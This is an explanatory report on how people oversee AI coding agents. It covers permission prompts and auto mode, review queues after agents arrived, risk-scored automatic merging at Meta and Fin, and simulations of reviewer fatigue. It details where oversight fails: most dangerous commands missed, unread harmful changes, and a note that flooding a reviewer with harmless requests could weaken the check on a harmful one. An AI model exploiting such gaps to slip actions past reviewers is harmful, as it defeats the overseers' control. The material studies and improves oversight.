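Another explanation for these failures is that people miss dangerous commands because the software presents them badly. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that companies make users responsible for oversight without giving them the means to do it. Users have to supervise the agent while trying to get a job done. The agent produces more intermediate material than anyone can follow, and the interface displays it in whatever form suits the agent's processing. Routine decisions encourage quick, habitual answers, and people don't easily switch to slow, deliberate thought when an unusual one comes up. They also argue that relying on the agent for months wears down the skills needed to check its work well. They connect this to what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983: the more a machine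 does, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails.

On this view, Anthropic measured how people perform with a poorly designed approval step, and a better one might have kept them useful. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that the software could make users record their own judgement before seeing the agent's recommendation, or have them state the assumption behind an approval when the stakes are high. It could also let the agent finish a logical unit of work and then show all the changes together. Employers could enforce breaks, rotate reviewers between tasks, and assign approval to someone who doesn't benefit from granting it. They could also plant known errors routinely, rather than once as Anthropic did, and respond to a miss with a rest or retraining.

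The data partly support this objection. If testers missed five in six dangerous commands while still fresh, the main problem must be something about the prompt or the situation rather than tiredness. The 39% rejection rate for plans also supports the objection, since a plan groups related steps and explains them in ordinary language.

Wu and colleagues come closest to testing whether better information helps reviewers, although their reviewer was a model. They built pairs of tasks with identical requests and commands, but the command ran a destructive tool in one task and a harmless tool in the other. When the model saw only the conversation, it wrongly blocked 61.8% of the harmless tasks, and 17.6% of the destructive tasks still ended in harm. They then ran each command in a disposable copy of the project first and gave the model a short report of what had changed, which reduced false blocks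 to 1.0% and harm to 7.8%. A person who sees only the command text lacks the same information and could presumably use the same report.

However, adding friction to prompts takes more of the user's time. Suppose an agent produces 100 prompts a day and the user spends 5 seconds on each, or about 8 minutes a day. A redesigned prompt that holds the user's attention for a minute would take 100 minutes a day, and with ten agents nearly 17 hours. One person therefore cannot carefully review every command when many agents work in parallel, however well the prompt is designed. The workable proposals reduce the number of decisions, such as by reviewing work in batches or leaving clear-cut checks to machines. Mitchell and colleagues recommend both, so their disagreement with Anthropic is narrower than it first looks, and concerns what the person should do once a machine handles the routine cases.

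Auto mode gives that person very little to do. The classifier sends its refusals back to the agent. Claude Code notifies the user of each blocked action, but normally stops for a decision only after repeated blocks, possibly hours into work the user has not followed. Bainbridge warned about this situation. Mitchell and colleagues propose ways to keep the reviewer in practice, but in their position paper they did not test these on people supervising agents. They also concede that users may dislike software that makes them think harder, and that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance. Repeating the planted-error test with redesigned prompts, on projects the testers cared about, would show how much of the 86% miss rate comes from the interface.

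Experienced users seem to have moved from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in when needed. The Decoder reported on an Anthropic study from February 2026, before auto mode existed, in which new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. Among users with roughly 750 sessions behind them, the share was over 40%, but they also interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5%. Watching takes less time per action and probably keeps users better informed than a stream of prompts, but actions no longer wait for approval, and the limits of fan-out still apply. An interruption may also come too late to prevent damage, and may have nothing to do with safety.

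Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems. For ordinary work, removing the prompts increases the amount of finished code. By Anthropic's count, auto mode users at business customers that adopted it ship about 25% more pull requests, though keener users may have adopted it first. The self-driving vehicle company Nuro runs agents in auto mode overnight, and its engineers find completed pull requests ready for review in the morning.

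## Code review queues in software companies

Some teams now merge agents' changes without human review, but at most companies, pull requests that agents finish overnight wait in a queue for a person to check the next day. In March, Platform Engineering (2026) reported that Nicholas Arcolano, head of research at Jellyfish, had found no company in the firm's data that let agents release code straight into a live product. Jellyfish sells software that companies use to track their engineers' work, and its records are the best evidence so far of how these queues changed after coding agents arrived.

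### What changed when firms adopted agents

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, a working paper by the Harvard economists Chen and Stratton (2026), uses Jellyfish's records to follow software from the first line of code to the finished task. The November version covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms between January 2021 and August 2026, according to the summary in Woodruff (2026), *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*. The data include code changes on GitHub, tasks in Jira (a program for tracking work), calendar meetings, and each firm's use of AI coding tools.

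Firms adopted agents at different times, so Chen and Stratton compared the change at each adopting firm with the change over the same months at firms that had not yet adopted them. Economists call this a staggered difference-in-differences design. In an invented example, one firm goes from 100 pull requests a month to 140 after adopting agents, while a firm that adopts a year later goes from 100 to 110. The estimated effect is 30 pull requests a month, because 10 of the extra 40 would probably have come anyway.

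The method works only if the adopters would have followed the same trend as the other firms without the agents. Chen and Stratton argue that this is plausible because security checks, legal approval and pilot projects take much longer at some firms than at others, for reasons that have little to do with growth. But firms chose when to adopt, and some may have changed their review rules or deadlines in the same months. The comparison cannot separate those changes from the effect of the agents.

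The estimated effects grew between the August version of the paper, which covers 718 firms up to March 2026, and the November version:

| After a firm adopts coding agents | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Review time per pull request | +49% | +56.1% (submission to approval) |
| Comments per pull request | +35% | +38.6% |
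| Finished tasks | no significant change | +13.7%, borderline significant |

Firms wrote much more code but finished only slightly more work, and the size of the second increase is still uncertain. In August, Chen and Stratton ruled out a rise of more than 12% in finished tasks, but their November estimate is 13.7%. Newer agents, five more months of data or the different set of firms could explain the change. Even 13.7% is well under half the rise in pull requests. Larger tasks don't seem to explain this gap. For the August version, Chen and Stratton trained a model to predict how long each task would take an engineer, and the average prediction did not change after adoption.

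In the November version, changes waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer, and reviews took 58.5% longer once begun. Individual companies can see much steeper rises. At the software company Assembled, the median wait for a first review rose from 3.5 hours to over 16 after engineers adopted agents, according to its chief technology officer (Wang, 2026, *Code review bottlenecks*). The engineers opened many more pull requests but merged only slightly more.

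Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found a similar gap in separate data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, they estimate that AI tools, up to and including autonomous agents, raised the number of commits (saved changes to code) by 180%, but projects by only 50% and releases by 30%. These figures do not isolate code review. In *AI boosts worker productivity*, Eastwood reports that the researchers attribute the gap to the human steps after coding, which also include testing and launching the product.

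### Too many changes or weaker drafts

Agents could lengthen the queue by submitting more changes than reviewers can handle, or by submitting weaker drafts that reviewers have to send back. Extra reviewers would help in either case, but if weak drafts are the problem, a firm can also shorten the queue by improving the drafts before review.

The two explanations predict different things about what happens inside each review. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-written article on the August version, gives the relevant results for size, requested changes and comments:

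| | Prediction if volume is the cause | Prediction if drafts are weaker | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for a reviewer | longer | longer | 59.9% longer (November) |
| Size of each pull request | unchanged, or larger if agents pack more into each | need not change | no significant change |
| Share with changes requested | unchanged, or lower if reviewers rush | higher | from 13% to about 25% |
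| Comments per pull request | unchanged, or lower if reviewers rush | higher | +35% |
| Time in review once begun | unchanged, or shorter if reviewers rush | longer | 58.5% longer (November) |

The near doubling of requested changes is the best evidence for weaker drafts, because having too much to read would not by itself give reviewers a reason to send back a larger share. A longer change gives a reviewer more to object to, but size is unlikely to explain the increase. Dividing the growth in lines by the growth in pull requests shows that the average pull request grew by only about 6% in both versions of the paper.

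The rise in comments is weaker evidence, because AI review tools also write comments. According to Pipeline Mag, these tools wrote 23.3% of review comments by March 2026. If the 35% rise includes their comments, people may have written only about 4% more per pull request than before (1.35 × 0.767 ≈ 1.04). AI tools are less likely to explain the rise in requested changes. They appeared on only 10.8% of pull requests, so they could not account for the whole 12-point increase even if they had requested changes on all of them.

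Pipeline Mag concludes that the bottleneck is the quality of the drafts and not their number. A rough calculation suggests that both matter. If reviewers send back a share p of changes in each round, the average change needs

rounds of review = 1/(1 − p)

When p rises from 13% to 25%, the average rises 16%, from 1.15 rounds to 1.33. The same version of the paper reports a 23% increase in the number of pull requests. Together, these increases produce about 43% more rounds of review, and the larger part comes from the additional pull requests. The calculation assumes that revised changes are as likely to come back as new ones, and that every round takes the same effort.

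Woodruff reports that, by Chen and Stratton's November estimate, coding labour fell by 22.7% and review labour rose by 43.4%. If labour here means working hours, reviewers' time grew faster than the number of pull requests. The queue should then have shrunk if each change took the same effort as before, but it grew. Weaker drafts would explain this, and so would a shortage of the right reviewers. In 82.8% of reviews, the reviewer already knew that part of the code, and a firm cannot quickly train more people who do. One junior engineer told Chen and Stratton that only one senior engineer could approve changes on a project, and that this person looked at the junior's work about once a week.

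Stricter standards could also lead reviewers to request more changes, even if the drafts were as good as before. The same junior engineer described a new rule, introduced after AI-generated commits caused outages, that required senior approval for AI-generated code. Such a rule lengthens the wait because fewer people can approve the code, and it encourages those who can to look harder. Firm-level averages don't show whether drafts got worse or reviewers got stricter. A firm could find out by having reviewers judge a mixture of old and new changes without knowing who or what wrote them.

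Bug reports give a partial check on whether the extra review helped. Chen and Stratton found no significant change in bug reports per developer after adoption, although each developer was submitting more code. Woodruff concludes that review was working as a safeguard under heavy load and withdraws an earlier claim that most teams had come to approve code with little scrutiny. That conclusion is reasonable, but Woodruff cautions that firms that pay for engineering analytics are probably more disciplined than most, and that bug reports are a poor substitute for data on outages.

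Review is a safeguard, but its slowness limits how much software companies can produce. Chen and Stratton simulated the next five years under two assumptions. If review continues at its current pace, software output rises by 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off, much as Amdahl's law would predict. If review speeds up as fast as coding, output rises by 341.4%. The simulation shows how much companies could gain from faster review, but not whether they could review that much faster without missing more errors. Woodruff worries that they will make review look faster by approving more changes automatically.

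### Reviewers' own accounts

Records of pull requests can't show why a reviewer took longer or how carefully they read. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company, most of them chosen for their heavy review loads. In July and August 2026 they then surveyed a random sample of people who had recently commented on code there. They used 2,590 responses, and the response rate was 9%, so people with strong feelings about review may be overrepresented.

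Respondents were 3.4 times as likely to agree as to disagree that they had difficulty keeping up with reviews. Among those who had worked before AI-assisted coding, 56% said that keeping up had become harder and 22% said it had become easier. They also felt more pressure to review quickly, and 47% said their reviews were more often less thorough than they wanted, while 19% said this happened less often. One interviewee said that authors in a rush "want an approval, they don't want a review."

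These answers qualify the view that reviewers are reading code more closely, but they are compatible with it. A reviewer may comment more than before and still feel that the code needed closer reading. The two studies also cover different organisations, and Newman and colleagues measured how reviewers judged their own work, not how many defects they missed.

On the quality of drafts, the survey gives a mixed answer:

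| Problem in pull requests | More often than before AI | Less often |
|---|---|---|
| Change too large | 60% | 13% |
| Author unable to explain or justify a change | 49% | 26% |
| Code subtly wrong | 40% | 26% |
| Too little evidence of testing | 34% | 34% |
| Author's revisions ignored the comments | 24% | 31% |
| Description lacked needed context | 20% | 47% |

Agents seem to have improved the parts of a pull request that are easy to generate, such as the description, but the remaining errors are harder to find. One interviewee described a change that fixed the reported problem but would have broken mail viewing for nearly everyone, which the team realised only after merging it. Reviewers also used to decide how closely to read a change partly by how much they trusted its author. Several interviewees said this no longer worked because they couldn't tell how much of a change the author had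 written or even read.

The answers about size conflict with Chen and Stratton's finding that pull requests did not grow significantly. Reviewers may remember a few enormous changes that barely affect a firm's average. The study may also have missed some real growth. Earlier research by Jellyfish found that AI-assisted pull requests contained 18% more code than others, which would raise a firm's average by only 9% if half of its pull requests were AI-assisted. Size could therefore be a serious problem for some reviewers without explaining the slowdown across hundreds of firms.

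### AI tools for review

Newman and colleagues measured whether and how often respondents used AI for review or saw AI-generated comments. None of these four measures was associated with less difficulty keeping up with reviews. People who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty, possibly because those with the longest queues were the most likely to look for help. One interviewee had built a review agent after realising that reviews could fill an eight-hour day.

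Most respondents thought AI had improved the quality of their reviews (78%) and made them faster (68%), but faster reviewers can still fall behind if the number of pull requests grows enough. For example, if AI cut the time per review by a quarter while the number of pull requests rose by 35.7%, total review time would still increase by about 2%. The survey also couldn't show how reviewers would cope without AI, because only 1% of respondents had no experience of AI review.

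The tools also create some checking work. When AI comments appeared on a pull request, 89% of respondents checked whether they were valid. More than half said the comments missed important issues at least half the time. After relying on AI, 46% worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient. Perhaps for these reasons, most used AI to help them read rather than to make decisions. The most common use was to understand a change, at 79%, while 23% let AI post unedited comments automatically.

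At one mid-sized company, however, AI review largely replaced human review, according to a study cited by Newman and colleagues. Management had ordered staff to double their output with AI, and review load rose in step with output.

### What developers found useful

The developers whom Newman and colleagues surveyed preferred improving changes before review to adding reviewers. Respondents marked the measures they had used or seen, then chose up to two as the most helpful:

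| Measure | Used or seen | Among the two most helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Expect authors to review their own change before submitting it | 41% | 27% |
| Tell reviewers what the author intended and decided | 36% | 26% |
| Write down unwritten knowledge about the code | 40% | 19% |
| Have managers encourage or reward review | 27% | 16% |
| Require a change to be ready before requesting review | 41% | 15% |
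| Block changes above a certain size or complexity | 18% | 11% |
| Assign more people or hours to review | 31% | 11% |

The right-hand column understates the appeal of measures that few people had tried. Only 12% had seen training or sessions for sharing knowledge and tools, but 10% put these among the two most helpful measures. Almost a third had seen their company assign more people or hours, but only about a third of those put this in their top two. Newman and colleagues asked what developers liked and did not measure whether any of these practices shortened queues or caught more errors.

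The most popular measure involving AI was also a check before submission. In one team, the manager asked everyone to run a shared review agent before opening a pull request, then used AI to verify that they had done so. This moves work from the reviewer to the author, who can fix mechanical errors without taking up a second person's time. It may also force authors to read code they would otherwise have passed on unread. But authors and reviewers look for different things, so a clean result from the author's agent doesn't show whether the change is a good idea.

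Reviewers have become more selective. In the survey, 57% said they now concentrated more on particular parts of a change, and 40% sorted their queue by importance or by where they could contribute most. In a separate question, 71% agreed that their reviews had shifted towards larger issues such as design and intent. These are choices by individual reviewers, whereas Meta has built a system that scores the risk of each change.

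The shift has drawbacks that defect counts don't measure. Reviewing used to be a way to teach junior colleagues, but 62% said it now felt less like mentoring. Some interviewees were reluctant to automate their reviews because they kept up with the product by reading other people's changes. If they stop, fewer people will know each part of the code well enough to review it later.

### Opinion surveys and vendors' figures

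Other surveys mainly show that many developers believe review cannot keep pace. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 69% of 202 developers agreed that reading agents' code line by line could not keep up with how fast agents produced it. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders by LeadDev, a publisher for software managers. CodeRabbit, which sells an AI review tool, sponsored the survey. Of the respondents, 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, and 47% said their organisations relied on coding agents to review code those same agents had written.

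In the same survey, 82% said developers still manually reviewed most or all AI-generated code before merging it, so the 47% figure doesn't mean that nearly half of these organisations had stopped using human reviewers. An agent may do a first pass before a person looks, but an agent that misunderstood the task while writing the code may make the same mistake while reviewing it. The human check may not be thorough either, since 58% said they understood the intent of AI-generated changes but not every detail.

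In LeadDev's survey, 38% of respondents thought review had slowed since their organisations adopted AI, while 25% thought it had become faster. The sample was small, and a vendor paid for the survey. The responses are useful as a record of what people in the industry think, but they don't measure how much longer a pull request waits.

Vendors and blogs often give more dramatic numbers. Code Board's *The Review Bottleneck*, for example, reports a 91% increase in review time and a 98% increase in merged pull requests. Such percentages are hard to interpret unless the publisher explains what it measured. "Review time" can mean the wait for a reviewer, the review itself or everything up to approval, and a few abandoned pull requests can raise the mean without changing the median. The choice of comparison group can also mislead. If the developers who adopt AI first were already the most productive,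 comparing them with their colleagues will attribute an existing difference to the tools.

Counts of pull requests can mislead as well. When Jellyfish gave an AI reviewer to 18 of its own engineers, they completed more than twice as many pull requests but wrote no more code, because they had changed how they packaged and shipped it. A firm that counted only pull requests would have concluded that its productivity had risen sharply and that it had twice as much work to review.

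Companies also tend to place the bottleneck near the product they sell. GitLab, which sells a platform covering review and testing, surveyed 1,528 software professionals, and IT Brew reports that 85% believed AI had moved the bottleneck away from writing code. Octopus Deploy, which sells tools for releasing software, replies that surveys like GitLab's overlook finished changes that have not yet reached users, and that the real constraint may be releasing them. This objection suits the company, but it is fair, because if merged changes wait weeks for release, faster review only moves the backlog from review to release.

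Chen and Stratton also depend on data from a vendor, Jellyfish, but they disclose how they used it. Jellyfish read their manuscript only to check for proprietary information, and they compared firms before and after adoption instead of comparing keen users with everyone else. In its own early commentary on the project, Jellyfish described pull requests as moving through the pipeline faster. In later versions of the paper, which had more data on agents, Chen and Stratton found that review had slowed.

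## Sorting work by risk: Meta, Fin and a simulated reviewer

Many reviewers already decide which changes to read closely. Triage replaces these individual choices with a rule for the whole team. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Microsoft told a US government consultation that humans should review only agents' higher-impact or uncertain actions.

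### Which items to check first

A reviewer with limited time should start where a minute of checking prevents the most harm:

priority = (chance of harm × size of harm × chance that review catches it)/minutes needed

Suppose a change to a payment system has a 2% chance of causing $50,000 of damage. A 30-minute review would catch the fault 60% of the time, so it prevents $600 of expected damage, or $20 a minute. A change to a settings file has a 1% chance of causing $20,000 of damage, and a 3-minute review would catch the fault at the same rate. That review prevents $120 of expected damage, or $40 a minute, so it should come first even though less is at stake.

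A third change has a 10% chance of causing $50,000 of damage, but the fault depends on rare timing, so an hour of reading would reveal it only 5% of the time. This is the most dangerous of the three changes, yet reading it prevents only about $4 of expected damage a minute. The team would do better to run a stress test or release the change gradually.

Sorting matters most when harmful items are rare. Suppose a company makes 1,000 changes a day, 10 of them harmful. Its reviewers can check 100 changes a day, and they catch 60% of the harmful ones they read.

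| Method of choosing the 100 | Harmful changes among them | Caught | Read but missed | Never read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 9 |
| A score that puts 7 of the 10 in the top tenth | 7 | 4.2 | 2.8 | 3 |
| A perfect score | 10 | 6 | 4 | 0 |

Reviewers using the imperfect score catch seven times as many harmful changes as they would by choosing at random, with no extra reviewing time. Even a flawless reviewer who chose at random would catch only one a day. With the score, reviewers wrongly approve almost as many harmful changes as the sorting fails to send them. At the 13.6% catch rate of the testers in Anthropic's permission-prompt study, reviewers using the same score would catch only about one harmful change a day.

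Extra reviewers also become less useful. Only three harmful changes remain after the first hundred on the list, so twice as many reviewers would catch at most 1.8 more a day.

### What the unread pile may contain

The company in the example doesn't know that three harmful changes a day go unread. It will learn about some of them when something breaks. To find out sooner, it has to have reviewers check a random sample of the changes scored as safe.

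Suppose reviewers spend a tenth of their capacity sampling the unread changes, checking 10 a day for 30 days, and find nothing wrong in any of the 300. If 1% of the unread changes were harmful, the chance of finding none in 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The sample therefore rules out a harmful share above about 1%, at 95% confidence. In general, n clean samples put an upper limit of about 3/n on the harmful share.

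If one percent of the 900 unread changes are harmful, that is still nine harmful changes a day, as many as would go unread if the company chose at random. A month of clean samples would barely show that the company's score is better than random choice.

Medical researchers have the same difficulty with rare side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to assessing the harms of treatments, warns that a finding of no events also depends on how thoroughly anyone looked. If the reviewers catch only 60% of harmful changes, 300 clean verdicts lower the limit only to about 1.7%, or 15 changes among 900. Lowering it to 0.1% would take 3,000 clean samples, even if the reviewers never missed anything. At 10 samples a day, that would take 300 days, and both the agents and the score would probably change in that time.

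Sampling is still worthwhile, because a company that reads only high-scoring changes will mostly find the kinds of harm its score already detects.

### Meta's risk score

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that changes per developer per month at Meta rose by 51% in a year, and significant lines in each change that a person merged rose by 105.9%. If both increases apply to the same changes, each developer now produces about 3.1 times as much code for others to review. AI agents account for more than 80% of the growth in changes. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting for review.

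Meta responded with RADAR, a system that reviews and merges low-risk changes without a person. It uses a machine-learning model that predicts how likely a change is to cause a production incident, meaning a failure in a live product. Meta first used the model to decide which changes were safe enough to merge during code freezes, when it normally holds changes back. Adams and colleagues give an example in which flagging the riskiest 10% of changes catches 60% of those that cause incidents. This is close to the invented score above, and would let the reviewers in that earlier example catch 3.6 harmful changes a day.

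A change written by an AI agent has to pass three checks. Fixed rules first exclude open-source code, code covered by US financial-reporting law, and changes from automated sources that Meta has not vetted. The change must then have a risk score among the safest 20%, or the safest 50% if its source has a strong safety record. Finally, an AI reviewer reads the code and approves it only if every part is on a list of safe types, such as formatting or the removal of unused code, and the reviewer's confidence is at least 8 out of 10. A change that fails any check goes to a person. A change that passes all three waits for a set period before merging, so that a person can still reject it.

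Meta also considers the source of each change. Its agents work from runbooks, prepared instructions for one type of change. To qualify for automatic merging, a runbook needs a 60-day record with no incidents, few reversals, few rejections by people and a minimum number of merged changes. Daily caps, from 10 to 2,000 changes, keep any one runbook from overwhelming the system. For scripts that make a fully specified edit without a language model, Meta approves the script once and skips the AI review of each change. This takes the least review work, but it works only when the output is predictable.

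The rules for code by human authors are stricter. By default, authors can merge only the safest 5% of these changes before a colleague reviews them. Changes that pass a further set of checks can skip the later review too. Authors can always choose to wait for a colleague's review before merging.

RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. The changes it merged were later reversed at a third of the rate for other changes and caused incidents at a fiftieth of the rate. Adams and colleagues report a reduction of "over 330%" in the median time to finish a change, but a time cannot fall by more than 100%. Houck interprets the figure as 3.3 times faster, or about 70% less time.

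The safety figures are less impressive than they look, because RADAR chooses the changes that are least likely to cause trouble. In Meta's example, the riskiest tenth of changes contains 60% of those that cause incidents, so a change in that tenth is 13.5 times as likely to cause an incident as one outside it. RADAR mostly draws on the safest half or less and then filters further, so its incident rate could be a fiftieth of the normal rate even if its AI reviewer contributed nothing. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that Meta did not assign changes to RADAR at random. Meta could learn more by also sending a random sample of the eligible changes to human reviewers and recording what they find.

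A better argument for skipping human review is that it would not have helped. Domain experts examined all the incidents and apparently concluded that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them, though the paper's note on this is loosely worded. The third factor in the priority formula is close to zero for such changes, so reading them would waste the reviewer's time.

Meta later loosened the risk threshold from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%, after which RADAR's approval rate reached 60.31%. Adams and colleagues saw no loss of safety, but they report results for all 535,290 changes together, without separating out those between the old and new thresholds, where any extra harm would appear. One organisation within Meta has loosened the threshold so far that the risk score effectively no longer filters machine-written changes, leaving the AI reviewer to filter them.

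### Small changes at Fin and sensitive actions at Nuro

Fin, a customer-service software company, favours small changes. *AI is approving our pull requests*, published under the company's older name, Intercom, reports that agents drive over 93% of Fin's pull requests. AI evaluates about 60% of all pull requests and approves over 19% of the total with no human reviewer, so roughly two thirds of those it evaluates don't get automatic approval.

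At Fin, several AI reviewers examine each change in parallel. One checks whether the code matches its description, another looks for errors in logic, and another looks for safety problems. They refuse large changes and tell the author to split them. The criteria also include the likely risk and how much of the product a fault could affect, according to Fin's *Webinar Q&A*. Each code repository also has rules about which areas need an engineer's approval. Fin began with fixed rules that approved only low-risk changes, such as edits to documentation and tests.

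The size limit encourages authors to submit small changes, which are easier to understand and reverse. But size is a poor measure of harm, since a single line can switch off a login check. In Fin's own example, a one-line change to on-screen text looked harmless, but the AI reviewer found that the new wording contradicted a validation rule elsewhere in the code.

A pilot of just over 100 automatically approved changes produced no reversals. By the 3/n rule, this shows only that the true reversal rate was probably below about 3%. The company reverses 0.53% of AI-written server code changes, so 100 such changes would probably have produced no reversals under the old process either.

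Intercom also emphasises that engineers reversed 5.39% of human-written server code, about ten times the rate for AI-written code. This comparison is about who wrote the code, not who reviewed it. If agents drive 93% of changes and AI alone approves 19%, people must have approved at least about four fifths of the agents' work. The difference in reversal rates may also reflect the kinds of task that engineers give to agents.

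*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes a prototype by Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving vehicle company Nuro. The prototype sent each action an agent wanted to take to a small AI model, which approved the routine ones, about 90% of the total, and sent anything sensitive to a person through Slack. If one agent produced 100 requests a day, the reviewer would see 10, but with ten agents the reviewer would be back to 100. This kind of sorting cuts review work by a fixed factor, and a company can soon cancel out that reduction by running more agents.

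Zhou abandoned the prototype when Anthropic released auto mode, which normally returns a refused action to the agent without asking a person. Some users still sort work by risk themselves. Zhou switches back to manual approval when the agent reviews a colleague's pull request for him. An engineer at Gusto, a small-business software company, checks every action by hand when a session touches live infrastructure. Anthropic published these accounts as customer stories, which include no error rates for the prototype.

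### A reviewer who gets tired

The worked example assumed that reviewers catch 60% of harmful changes however many they read. If each review instead makes reviewers less reliable, every extra item raises the chance that they miss a harmful change later. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) estimates this effect by simulating a reviewer who gets tired.

The simulation used 125 actions that a coding agent might take, such as installing a package or deleting files. Turan deliberately included many ambiguous and disguised cases, and labelled 42 actions as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block. Fixed rules and an AI model gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100. The system escalated every action at or above a chosen threshold to the reviewer and allowed the rest.

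Turan first assumed a perfect reviewer. A needless escalation cost 1 point, allowing an action that needed approval cost 5, and allowing one that the system should have blocked cost 50. With those costs, the best policy was to escalate almost everything. Turan then replaced the perfect reviewer with one whose reliability falls:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

ℓ is the number of actions the reviewer has handled so far, C is the number they can handle before getting tired, and r is the chance of catching a dangerous action. With C = 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action among the first 25 actions. By the 45th action the chance has fallen to 60%, and from the 65th it stays at 20%.

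| Capacity C | Safest share to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through when everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The set contains 83 dangerous actions, some that needed approval and some that should be blocked. With C = 25, about 47 of them get through if the system escalates everything, compared with about 35 if it escalates 64%. At the lower rate, the system misses some dangerous actions, but the reviewer is less tired when reviewing the others.

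The formula also shows when one more escalation is worthwhile. Suppose the reviewer's reliability has fallen to 80% and ten dangerous actions are still to come before reliability reaches its minimum. Another escalation lowers the chance of catching each of the ten by 2 percentage points, which adds 0.2 expected misses. Escalating an action with probability p of being dangerous prevents 0.8p expected misses, so it is worthwhile only if p is above 25%.

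Turan states that the result follows from the assumed fatigue curve and is not a finding about real people. Averaging the formula over all 125 positions with C = 25 confirms this, giving a miss rate of about 52%, close to the 57% in the table. The order of the actions probably explains the difference. If the reviewer's reliability stayed constant, even at 20%, escalating more actions would never let more dangerous actions through.

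The direction of the curve is plausible, since Anthropic's testers also caught fewer dangerous commands late in a session, but they caught only about 17% at the start, whereas the simulated reviewer starts at 100%. The simulated reviewer also never takes a break. The best rate for ordinary work would probably be much lower than 64–72%, because two thirds of the actions in the set were dangerous, whereas most of what an agent does in practice is harmless.

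Turan credits the main ideas to earlier research. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) introduced FALCON, a system that decides whether an AI model or a person should classify each image in a series. It keeps count of how many images the person has handled. In one of the paper's fatigue curves, the simulated person's accuracy starts at 90%, rises to 100% after a short warm-up, and then falls towards 70%. FALCON was more accurate than methods that assume constant human performance, whatever share of the images went to the person.

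*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) describes DeCCaF, a system that assigns fraud alerts to analysts. It predicts how likely each analyst is to judge a case wrongly, then assigns the cases to minimise the total cost of errors without exceeding any analyst's workload limit. In tests with teams of nine simulated analysts, it reduced that cost by an average of 8.4%. The simulation limited the analysts' time but did not model fatigue.

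All three studies used simulated reviewers, so they show how to sort work for a reviewer whose behaviour is already known. Turan knows of no measured fatigue curve for people who review agents' actions. The simulation also suggests that anyone who can overload a reviewer with harmless requests could weaken the check on a harmful one.

### Limits that slow the agents

Sorting sends fewer items to reviewers, but they can still receive more than they can handle. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute wrote for Australia's industry department, proposes setting a maximum sustainable load per reviewer for each risk level and time period. When the load exceeds this limit, the system has to slow down, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers.

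A reviewer who needs 10 minutes per item and should be busy no more than 70% of the time can handle at most 4.2 items an hour. If each agent produces an item every four hours and 40% of items need a person, each agent adds 0.1 items an hour, so the reviewer can support 42 agents. A company with 50 agents would have to pause eight of them or find more review time.

Queue length cannot show whether the limit is right, because a reviewer can keep the queue short by approving everything unread. The Gradient Institute therefore recommends tracking how long reviewers spend on each item, how often they overrule the agent, and how many planted errors they catch. If the share of planted errors caught fell from 60% to 40% while the queue stayed short, the organisation would know it needed a lower limit.

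*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a legal framework that would build a similar limit into each agent's formal authority. Too many escalations would either narrow what the agent may do or trigger a requirement for a second approver. Narrowing the agent's authority should relieve reviewers, but adding a second approver would roughly double the human time per item when reviewers have the least time to spare. The framework would also record each approval under a person's name, which would make careless approvals traceable, but it doesn't cover how well that person judges each case.

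Neither proposal reports a test of its limit. Meta's daily caps on runbooks are the nearest equivalent in use, but they depend on each runbook's safety record, not on how much its reviewers can handle. Any such limit reduces output when it takes effect, and a manager with a deadline may find it easier to raise the limit than to pause the agents.

### Where sorting by risk fails

Triage requires some agreement about what counts as risky. Turan had AI models label the 125 actions while playing three reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one focused on compliance. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe and the cautious one only 45. Overall agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Since the reviewers were simulated, this doesn't measure how much human reviewers disagree.

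Reviewers may disagree less if they rate separate features of an action instead of giving it a single label. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a test of how agents handle risky situations, distinguishes features such as how harmful an action's direct output is, how many people or other parties it affects, whether anyone can stop it before it takes effect, and how far its effects can be undone. But reviewers who agree on all of these may still disagree about how much risk to accept, and more data won't settle that. Meta lets each organisation within the company set its own threshold, which at least makes clear who is responsible for the choice.

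Rare harms pose a different problem, because sampling seldom finds them and a model that learns from past incidents would have few examples of them. At RADAR's peak of 25,000 changes a day, a fault that occurs once in 100,000 changes would appear about every four days, but ruling out a fault that rare by sampling would take about 300,000 clean checks. Meta's 60-day record has the same weakness, since a runbook with 300 clean changes could still cause harm in one change out of 100.

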